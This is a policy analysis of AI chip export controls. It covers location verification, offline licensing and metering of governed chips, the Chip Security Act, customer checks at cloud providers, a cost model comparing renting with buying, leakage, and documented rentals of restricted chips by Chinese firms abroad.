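# Renting foreign computing power instead of buying governed AI chips, and how far customer checks prevent it

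## Governed chips, rented computing power and customer checks

AI chips are processors for the very large amounts of parallel arithmetic that training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the leading seller. Training a top model takes thousands of them working together for weeks, and only a handful of firms can make them, so governments have come to see the chip as a convenient point of control. Since 2022 the United States has required a license for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. (US government documents since 2026 often write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where others write AI.)

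An export license determines who may receive a chip but does little to control what happens to it afterwards. Smugglers have moved many chips to China through third countries, so several proposals would keep a check on chips after they are sold. A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in or contractual feature that lets someone other than its owner check or limit its location or use.

A buyer who dislikes such features can instead rent chips in somebody else's data center and use them over a network, which is called remote access. The renter gets ungoverned compute (computing power) if the chips lack the features or if the features don't apply to the person renting. It is unclear whether buyers would rent to avoid governed chips, whether risky work would then gather in the countries with the weakest oversight, and how far customer checks could prevent this. Nearly all the renting that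 reporters have documented is by Chinese firms that are barred from buying the best American chips at all. There is much less documentation of buyers who could have a governed chip but turn it down.

### Location verification

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country where it should be. In the best-developed method, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explained in 2025, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took. Signals travel no faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the paperwork puts a chip in Kuala Lumpur but it is really in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometers away, it could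 not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in under about 17 milliseconds. Cheating cannot shorten the minimum delay, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean only a bad connection. GPS would not work, because its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

Timing checks would cost little. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year. But Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing, because a chip in a crate can't respond to signals. Avellar would use timing for first detection, then send inspectors or demand a live video tour if something looks wrong. Inspectors are expensive, and an owner could fake the video with AI.

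Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its exchanges with Nvidia's servers. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was available first for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip generation at the time. Customers could choose not to install it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling.

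That objection is now somewhat weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On November 30 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) would have to use the tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the tool is meant to verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties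 for a provider that refuses. By comparison, the Commerce Department had by May approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, none of which had yet shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Accounts differ on how much location data Nvidia receives. Jacobs wrote that Nvidia can see when a chip turns up in a region where it should not be. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, adds that the software does not by default require the owner to share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government. The owner sees all the data on a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud, and BIS now sees it too for foreign neoclouds.

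### The Chip Security Act

US law did not require any of this in early December 2026, but the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, may soon change that. It would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips that leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by 42 votes to none (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in the first days of December, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law.

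The Chip Security Act would require less than its reputation suggests. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that version, periodic on-site audits or inventories count as a "chip security mechanism", as does signal timing, and the Commerce Department chooses which to require. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced", so an owner with something to hide could move it before the auditors arrive. She also objects that the main requirement would start up to a year after enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version, and that stronger mechanisms might arrive only after about four years.

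Industry's main argument against the bill was that it might not be feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. He says people at Nvidia told him privately that of course they could do it, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The feasibility argument is hard to defend now that Nvidia imposes location checks on its own foreign customers.

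The 2025 version of the bill would not require chips to have a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area), according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page in favor of the bill.

### Offline licensing and workload metering

Offline licensing would let a chip work at full capacity only while it holds a valid, renewable license file. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, signs each file for one particular chip. The chip checks the signature, and when the license runs out it slows down or stops until a new file arrives. It needs no live connection, since a technician could carry the file in on a memory stick. Unlike location verification, which produces a report that an official must act on, licensing lets the issuer simply decline to renew, so a smuggled chip loses its value within one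 license period.

At the end of 2026, offline licensing exists neither in Nvidia's products nor in US law. Nvidia told reporters in December 2025 that its GPUs have no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking half of his plan. According to Infobae, he intends to propose next year that advanced processors need a license to operate.

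Workload metering means that the chip records how much computation it has done and of what kind. An inspector could compare the record with what the owner declared. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for six weeks are probably training a model, whereas the same chips answering separate short requests are probably serving one to the public. Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing product. It logs how busy each GPU is, how heavily it uses its memory and how much traffic passes between machines. But the logs are meant to help the operator tune the data center. The operator installs and manages the program, and no outsider has a right to the log. No current US law requires metering, and neither does the Chip Security Act as its supporters and critics describe it.

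### Who stands between the chip and its user

Several companies may stand between a rented chip and the person whose program runs on it. The chips usually belong to a cloud provider, which may be a giant such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a neocloud. The provider often puts its servers in a building run by another company, which leases out floor space, power and cooling in an arrangement called co-location. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, depended on a landlord for its space in Malaysia, even though the nonprofit C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. In April 2026 the landlord ended the contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to someone else, Tom's Hardware reported. In November, as Lau and colleagues note, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the register of foreign organizations that need a special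 license to receive US goods.

What the provider can learn about the user depends on what it rents out.

| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the chip's owner can know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare server | The whole machine, including its operating system | The contract party, the hours, the power draw and the network traffic |
| Virtual machine | A slice of a machine, behind a layer of the provider's software | The same, plus whatever that layer can observe |
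| Whole cluster on a multi-year contract | Hundreds or thousands of linked servers, sometimes a building's worth | The contract party, usually in detail, and the scale of the work |
| Resold capacity | Whatever the intermediary passes on | The intermediary, and perhaps nothing about the user |

According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time. Nobody signs such a contract anonymously, so the provider knows its customer well. But the provider can lose track of who is using the chips when that customer resells the computing power. If company A leases a cluster and sells hours on it to company B, whose engineers log in from a third country, the provider may have checked A carefully and still be unable to name B.

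According to Tan, providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, although they have the technical ability to. Location checks do not detect remote use either, since a chip in Malaysia passes them even when its user is in Shanghai. Nvidia has also tried a contractual limit, asking its buyers not to rent more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Infobae. Buyers can honor that request only if they know who their renters are.

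### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to find out who a customer is, who owns it and, sometimes, what it will do with the service. The rules come from banking. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, urged banks to determine their customers' true identities to keep criminal money out. A 2016 US Treasury rule set out four duties that are still a good checklist.

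Identity means matching a name to reliable documents. Beneficial ownership means finding the people who own or control a company. The Treasury rule asked for anyone who holds 25 percent or more, plus one person who controls it. Shell companies are used to hide these people, and Avellar suggests software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted firms. Purpose means asking what the account is for. For example, a cloud provider could check whether a customer that calls itself a film studio has made any films. Monitoring means watching whether the customer's conduct fits that purpose and reporting it when it does not.

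Monitoring is the hardest part of banks' customer checks to apply to cloud providers. A bank's ledger shows the amount and recipient of every payment, but a cloud provider's records can show only that, for example, 2,000 chips ran at full power for six weeks. The provider must then guess what the customer used them for, or open files that it has told the customer it will not open.

Exporters of goods already carry out a more limited form of customer checks. BIS publishes "Know Your Customer" (KYC) guidance with a list of red flags, which a 2026 Senate Banking Committee document on Nvidia cites. But an exporter's involvement with a chip largely ends at delivery, so Avellar treats KYC as a check before export that cannot be used for monitoring afterwards. A cloud provider is better placed to monitor customers, at least in principle, because it deals with them every day for years and can cut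 off their access within hours.

### Three meanings of "permissive"

A permissive jurisdiction is a country where cloud providers don't have to identify their customers or report how they use the service, or where nobody enforces these duties. Critics of foreign data centers also call a country permissive if its laws let providers serve customers whom another state restricts. Each of these situations needs a different remedy.

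Where the law doesn't require providers to identify customers, a provider can legally rent computing power to a mailbox company without asking any questions. A legislature can change that by adding the requirement. Where the requirement exists but isn't enforced, regulators lack inspectors and money. Bank regulators have long dealt with this gap between law and enforcement, and the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, grades countries separately on their laws and on whether those laws work. Rich countries have the problem too. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology.

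Most American complaints about Southeast Asian data centers concern the remaining situation, in which the host country has no rule against the customer. A provider there may know that its client is a Chinese technology company, file every form and break no local law. For a long time it broke no American law either. Tan wrote in May 2026 that Chinese firms could legally rent restricted chips in third countries and even inside the United States. BIS did not move to restrict such remote access until it issued a rule in November. Better identification does not help here until someone with authority tells the provider whom to refuse. If that someone is a foreign government, the host country has reasons to object, since it stands to lose revenue and have another state's regulators intervene in infrastructure on its soil.

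## Why a buyer might rent: the argument and its costs

Renting helps a buyer avoid governance only when the feature it dislikes affects the chip's owner but not its user. That is true of location verification and partly true of offline licensing. It is true of workload metering only if the provider does not share the readings.

### What renting escapes

Location checks don't detect remote use, so a renter escapes them. The provider installs the software and answers the auditors, and the renter may never know about either. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia's new tracking requirement also falls on the company that operates the chips. Location checks still have some value against renting, because they establish that the chip remains in a country whose officials can question the provider, and a manufacturer that knows where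 its chips are can refuse to sell that provider more.

The data center holds the offline license file, so a renter has nothing to renew and doesn't deal with the issuer. Renting therefore helps a buyer who only objects to the paperwork or to giving its name to a foreign government. It doesn't protect a buyer against a shutdown, because if the issuer declines to renew, the chips slow down or stop for whoever is using them, and the renter can't appeal. The issuer could also renew only for providers that report their customers, which would make the license an indirect check on renters. A company worried about the US government switching off its computing would therefore need chips that run without a US license, which in practice means Chinese chips or older American ones.

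A meter records six weeks of heavy traffic between chips whether the user owns or rents them. To avoid metering, a renter needs either chips without a meter, such as older Nvidia generations (the A100, H100 and H200) or Huawei's Ascend line, or a provider that won't pass on the readings. Relying on the provider stops working if the meter reports directly to a regulator, and the supply of older chips shrinks as they wear out.

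Metering and offline licensing are still only proposals, so the location check is the one feature a buyer can avoid today by renting. Because that check burdens a lawful owner very little, probably few firms now rent mainly to avoid governance. Most of the argument concerns chips that may go on sale in a few years.

Heim and Egan (2023) made an earlier argument that points the other way. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, their comment submitted to BIS, held that renting out computing power gives a government more control than selling chips does. A provider can cut a customer off and already measures its usage for billing, while a seller can do neither once the chip is sold. Heim and Egan noted that mechanisms built into chips might one day change this for owners. Until chips reveal more than providers do, owning is more private than renting.

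### The rent-or-buy comparison

A buyer who can lawfully get a governed chip should rent instead if

R + M + S + qL < B + G

The terms all cover the same period:

- R is the rent.
- M is the cost of moving data and staff to work in somebody else's data center.
- S is the expected cost of exposing data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to the provider.
- q is the chance that the renter loses access before the contract ends, and L is what it loses if that happens.
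- B is the cost of owning the chips, minus their resale value.
- G is the most the buyer would pay to avoid governance.

G is the hardest of these to observe, since nobody sells the same chip with and without governance. It is easier to calculate the break-even value of G, which is R + M + S + qL − B. A buyer rents if its G is higher than that.

Suppose a firm needs 1,000 B200s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for three years. Providers negotiate large leases in private, so the rent has to be estimated from smaller deals. In mid-2026, DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B200 (8 GPUs)* advertised a server with eight B200s from $30,228 a month, or about $5.18 per chip per hour. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which draws on the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that B200 rents rose between May and November by 28 percent for immediate rentals and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. Applying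 those increases to DataPacket's price suggests an hourly rent of between $5.90 and $6.60 per chip now. This example uses $6, as does a comparison by Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs.

Purchase prices for an eight-chip B200 server vary a lot. Thunder Compute estimates $450,000 to $550,000. Vipera's *GIGABYTE G893-ZD1-AAX5 HGX™ B200 8-GPU SERVER* lists one at $795,000, while Exxact offered a configuration for about $335,000 in 2025. At $500,000 each, the 125 servers would cost $62.5 million.

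The owner must also house and power the chips. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NBRT* rates each B200 at 1,000 watts, and the processors, fans and network switches around it might double that. The example assumes 2 kilowatts per chip and $200 per kilowatt per month for space, power and cooling. It also assumes another $13 million for switches, repairs and staff.

The money tied up in chips also has a cost. IREN, a neocloud, has borrowed against its GPUs at 6 to 9.5 percent, according to NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the example uses 8 percent. For resale value, the example follows the usual accounting rule that a GPU loses value evenly over six years, so half the purchase price remains after three.

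The same IREN call helps in estimating L. One of IREN's five-year customers prepaid about 90 percent of the cost of the chips. On similar terms, the firm in the example would prepay $56 million. If it lost access at the start and got no refund, it would lose that money and still have to rent the same capacity elsewhere. Adding an assumed $44 million for delay brings L to $100 million.

| Term | Amount ($ million) | Basis |
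|---|---|---|
| R | 158 | 1,000 chips × 26,280 hours × $6 |
| M | 3 | Assumption |
| S | 5 | Assumption: a 1 percent chance of losing secrets worth $500 million |
| L | 100 | Lost prepayment of 56, plus an assumed 44 for delay |
| B | 70 | Servers 62.5, housing and power 14.4, switches, repairs and staff 13, interest 11.3, less resale 31.3 |

The break-even G is then $96 million (158 + 3 + 5 − 70) plus $100 million times q. The table also shows the result for a firm with much more to lose, such as an AI developer whose main product depends on the cluster.

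| Chance of losing access (q) | Break-even G if L is $100 million | Break-even G if L is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $96 million | $96 million |
| 10 percent | $106 million | $196 million |
| 25 percent | $121 million | $346 million |
| 50 percent | $146 million | $596 million |

Even if renting carried no risk of losing access, it would make sense only if the firm valued freedom from governance at $96,000 or more per chip, about twice the price of a B200, and very few lawful buyers would. The firm might also worry that the issuer could refuse to renew its offline license, which would leave it with $62.5 million of useless servers and the same $44 million cost of delay. For renting to be cheaper on that basis, the firm would have to think the chance of refusal was at least about 90 percent.

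None of the changes to the inputs that seem reasonable for late 2026 reverses this result:

- With no resale value at all, the break-even G at q = 0 falls to $65 million.
- At Vipera's server price it is about $71 million.
- IREN's five-year contracts bring in $22 million a year per megawatt, which would be $132 million over three years for a two-megawatt cluster and would put the break-even G at $70 million.

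The resale assumption could be too low or too high. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for every GPU model tracked by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were 9 to 143 percent higher than steady six-year depreciation would imply, so old chips may keep more than half their value. But thousands of newer B300s reportedly went up for sale after the US tightened its rules in November (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

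The rent matters far more than any of this. Andreessen Horowitz found that B200 rents had risen 120 percent since January, so if the price is $6 now, it was roughly $2.70 then. At the January price, R would be only $72 million and the break-even G about $10 million, so a firm that saw a 10 percent chance of a license refusal would have had reason to rent. The case for renting to avoid governance is weak at the end of 2026 because computing power is scarce and rents are high, but it could become strong again if rents fell back to where they were a year ago. A governed chip with a meter or a license is probably years away, so today's rents are a poor guide to the choice buyers would face.

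Whether a firm should rent also depends on how long it needs the chips. The example assumes that they run day and night for three years. A firm that needs them for less than about 14 months, and would leave them idle afterward, should rent even if it doesn't mind governance. Many ordinary customers rent for this reason, so an inspector can't infer from renting alone that a customer has something to hide.

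Renters also face problems that the hourly price doesn't reflect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* (2026) lists shared capacity, delays over long network links, limited freedom to customize the system and sometimes a queue. Chinese developers who had rented Blackwell chips found it costly and awkward, and they may have to spread their work over smaller groups of chips than they would like. M should include these problems, and $3 million could be much too low for a firm that trains large models. Renters also risk price increases at renewal, which owners don't. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Nvidia's finance chief as saying that customers who renewed multiyear rentals of the company's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

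### Smuggled chips, domestic chips and staying put

The formula compares renting with buying a governed chip, but a buyer has other choices. Most firms would probably accept the governed chip. A bank that trains fraud detectors in its own building would lose nothing from a location check, and little if a regulator learned how busy its machines were.

A firm barred from buying the chip has to compare the cost of renting with black-market prices instead. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that in late November sellers in China were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's stronger successor to the B200, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. These are asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many of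 the sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

At $3 million each, 125 servers would cost $375 million. Three years of ownership would come to about $282 million under the earlier assumptions about housing, interest and resale. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour. At that price, renting 1,000 B300s outside China for the same three years would cost $189 million, or $197 million with M and S added. If L is $100 million, a Chinese firm would therefore turn to smugglers only if it thought its chance of losing a foreign rental was above 85 percent. If L is $1 billion, the threshold falls to 9 percent.

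That explains why Chinese firms rented abroad in large numbers without any dislike of governance. It also shows what happens when q jumps, as it does under a US rule in force since November 19. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review (2026) calculates that the limit corresponds to about 334 B200s, so a Chinese-owned firm that wanted the cluster in the example would be at three times the limit. Some such firms will now turn to smuggled servers, or rent them inside China. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes Chinese customers increasingly leasing machines that they can't afford to buy. However, a trader quoted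 by Hindustan Times expected the current stock to run out in two or three months.

Governed chips would make smuggling less attractive. Offline licenses would leave smuggled chips nearly worthless, and location checks would show the manufacturer which customers had lost track of their servers. If both worked as their supporters hope, more of the firms that want forbidden computing power would try to rent it instead of smuggling chips.

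Older Nvidia chips already in China are a cheaper alternative than smuggled B300s. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* quotes a five-year lease on H200s at 22.92 yuan per chip-hour, a little over $3. About 2,270 H200s equal 1,000 B200s in total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's power, so an equivalent H200 cluster would cost between $185 million and $200 million over three years. That is perhaps a fifth more than renting B200s abroad, but no foreign official could inspect the cluster. The comparison overstates the older chips' performance, because a job spread over more than twice as many chips loses more time to communication. The offer also covered only 64 servers, about 500 chips.

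Chinese-made chips would free a buyer from American governance, but there aren't enough of them. Downing puts domestic supply at no more than 3.5 million chips against demand of more than 5 million. Buyers outside China would have even more trouble getting them because, according to Tan, Chinese makers have a severe shortage of chips to export. Developers who have built everything on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would also have to rewrite much of their software. Tan thinks Chinese chips could still spread, because customer checks cost providers money and drive away clients. A foreign data center might decide that it is simpler to install Chinese chips, which come with no American conditions. Renters could then get ungoverned compute without finding a careless provider, and the US government would lose its leverage over the data center too.

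### Would risky work gather where oversight is weak?

Buyers with the most to hide should dislike governance most, and so have the highest G. If governed chips became standard, these buyers would be the first to rent abroad instead, while firms with nothing to hide kept buying. They would also choose their provider carefully. A provider that asks no questions is less likely to look at a customer's files, which lowers S, and has fewer grounds for cutting the customer off, which lowers q. Honest customers don't much care about these things, so the lax provider's clients would on average have more to hide than other providers' clients.

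Heim and Egan warned that cloud rules carry a similar danger, because if the United States acted alone, customers might seek out less regulated countries and global cloud companies might shift their business to foreign entities. There is already some sign of this. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer to rent in third countries, even though renting inside the United States was also legal, because they know that Washington can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. The companies have not said this, but Tan's inference fits their behavior.

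How strongly providers compete for such customers depends on the market. GPU capacity was sold out early in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A provider could therefore turn away a doubtful client and find another the next day. After the November rule, Asian providers that had counted on Chinese tenants had spare chips, and the average rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour in about a month. A provider with empty racks and a loan to repay has a strong reason not to check its customers closely. However, The Business Times reports that these providers were looking for American buyers, which is the opposite of what the concentration argument implies. They may expect to need Nvidia's goodwill later.

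The main objection to the argument is that renting is also risky for people with a lot to hide, because the provider has possession of the machines. It can log what they do, hand the logs to the police or switch the machines off partway through. Suppose a group wants the 1,000 B200s for something illegal and would pay $200 million to avoid a governed chip, well above the $96 million in the example. If it puts S at $50 million, L at $500 million and q at 25 percent, its break-even G rises to $266 million. That is more than the $200 million it would pay, so renting is no longer worth it. Concentration depends on whether G rises faster than S and qL as the work gets riskier, and there is no good reason to think it always does.

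Renting from a lax provider can also be risky. A company that ignores its own government's rules may mishandle a customer's secrets too. It is also more likely to lose its supply of chips, its financing or its building. Megaspeed lost its data center space in Malaysia, and customers of a company in that position could lose access through no fault of their own.

Large clusters are also few and hard to hide. Under the example's assumptions, 5,000 B200s draw about 10 megawatts. In 2025, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centers above that size. Such a site needs financing, a grid connection and chips that only a few companies make. A firm that trains the largest models needs many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so it can rent only at sites that officials can list.

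This reply is strong for large training runs but weak for small jobs, and much dangerous work could be small. Adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and a customer who wants to strip the safeguards from a published model may need only a few servers for a few days. Thousands of providers could supply that, and an order of this size doesn't stand out from other customers' orders.

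Which work counts as large depends on the threshold officials choose. The scheme that Heim and Egan supported in 2023 would have applied customer checks to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The 1,000 B200s in the example can perform at most about 2.25 × 10^18 operations a second at the precision common in training, so they would need around 17 months at full speed to reach that threshold, and several years at realistic speeds. The November rule's threshold is much lower and covers capacity, so it would apply to the same cluster from the first day if the renter were Chinese-owned.

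A renter can also try to stay under any limit by dividing its work among providers. Four unconnected providers could each supply 250 B200s without any of them exceeding the November rule's limit. Tan mentions this tactic along with shell companies and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. Chips in four separate buildings can't exchange data as fast as chips in one, so splitting would greatly slow a single large training run but hardly affect many separate small jobs.

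Heim and Egan proposed private set intersection as a remedy, a technique that lets companies find the names that appear on all their lists without showing each other the rest. A provider would learn that a customer just under the limit was also a heavy user elsewhere, without learning anything about its competitors' other clients. The method depends on every provider taking part. A provider that has attracted customers by not asking questions has no reason to join, and without its list the comparison would miss the customers it is meant to find.

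### Leakage

When a rule reduces an activity in one place, leakage is the share of the lost activity that reappears where the rule does not apply. An invented example shows why leakage can be low overall but high for risky training runs. Suppose companies in country A carry out 100 training runs a year, 10 of them risky, and country B has 50, 2 of them risky. Country A then requires governed chips with meters.

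| | Ordinary runs | Risky runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A before the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In A after the rule | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Reduction in A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, reappearing in B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Leakage | 20 percent | 80 percent | 40 percent |

Overall leakage of 40 percent makes the rule look better at stopping risky runs than it is, because only 2 of the 18 runs it eliminated were risky. Country B now has 62 runs, of which 10 are risky, up from 4 percent to 16 percent. If B's providers know nothing about their customers, the rule has moved eight risky runs from a country with at least some oversight to one with less. If they check their customers well, officials in B have a shorter list of suspects than officials in A had before.

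Counting runs can mislead because one very large run that moves abroad can matter more than dozens of small ones that stay. It makes sense to measure leakage in computing power for large training runs and in number of jobs for small dangerous jobs, so a single figure can't describe both.

Leakage through each exit also needs to be counted separately. In the example, some of the 12 runs that reappear in B might use smuggled or domestic chips, which customer checks at cloud providers would not affect. If nine of the 12 used rented chips, perfect checks in B could cut leakage from 40 percent to 10 percent, but only if none of the nine moved to another exit or a third country.

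Real leakage is much harder to calculate, because nobody knows how many runs would have happened without the rule. News reports of foreign rentals give some idea of how much work has moved abroad, but not of how much the rule prevented. For export controls, they don't even show whether a firm that rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia would otherwise have bought 10,000 or 30,000 for use at home.

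## Reported rentals by firms that could not buy the chips

Most public information about these rentals comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, whose reporters relied mainly on anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated their stories, so a deal that appears in many articles may still rest on one reporter's sources. Company accounts partly support the reports about two firms, the Japanese provider Datasection and Singapore's Megaspeed. Some of the other figures are for chips that a provider only planned to install.

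| Renter | Provider and place | Chips | Reported value | First report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed, Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers | Unknown | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | About $100 million for the hardware | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Unnamed non-Chinese owners, Southeast Asia | High-end Nvidia chips, number unknown | Unknown | Financial Times, November 2025 |
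| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka area and probably Sydney | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | More than $1.2 billion in contracts | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | More than $2.5 billion for the hardware | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 GPUs | Unknown | Financial Times, November 2026 |
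| Moonshot AI | Neoclouds in Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwells, under discussion | Unknown | Financial Times, November 2026 |

### Southeast Asia

The path of the chips is best documented for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. According to Fudzilla's summary of a Wall Street Journal account, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks from Aivres in mid-2024. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Aivres can still trade with Nvidia because it is an American company.

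PC Gamer wrote that the chips made their way to China. Tom's Hardware reports instead that a company in Jakarta has them, that INF Tech uses them remotely, and that lawyers consider this completely legal. The location matters because shipping the same racks to Shanghai without a license would have been a crime.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned a deployment more than fifteen times as large in Malaysia. It was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 500 Blackwell systems. Aolani would buy them from Aivres, the server maker that also supplied Indosat, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware in operation, so it would have had to grow about 25-fold, mostly to serve one customer. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its growing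 business with foreign customers, according to Reuters. It was also negotiating for more capacity in Indonesia, The Decoder reported.

Aolani's purchase of 36,000 chips is best treated as a plan. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that in November 2026 bankers were reassessing whether to finance it after the US changed its rules, and that Aolani said it was working to remain compliant. Another Malaysian site, known as A201, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology giant, according to the New York Times, as cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

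Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times (*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, republished in The Irish Times, 2025). They typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. But Chinese rules don't let them take private data out of the country, so if a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its own records, the training has to happen in China.

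The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, because sending it over the network would have been slow and might have attracted attention. They trained a model on about 300 Nvidia servers that their employer had leased there, then flew home with the weights. The employer had earlier leased through a Singapore subsidiary, but switched after Nvidia and its resellers began to check end users more closely. The new lease was held by a newly registered Malaysian company with Malaysian directors, so a check of the name on the contract would have shown a local customer.

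### Japan, Europe and the American clouds

Datasection was a marketing services company until it moved into AI data centers in 2024. It owns the chips that Tencent reportedly uses and keeps some of them in a data center near Osaka, according to Benzinga (2025). Wccftech quotes the Financial Times as saying that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for much of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent. Orders listed by DIGITIMES suggest that the 15,000 consist of 5,000 B200s and a separate cluster of 10,000 B300s in Sydney, although some accounts describe them all as B200s in Japan.

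If the contracts covered all 15,000 chips for three years, Tencent would be paying about $3 per chip-hour. By signing long contracts early, it would have secured a price of about half the late-2026 rent assumed in the example above.

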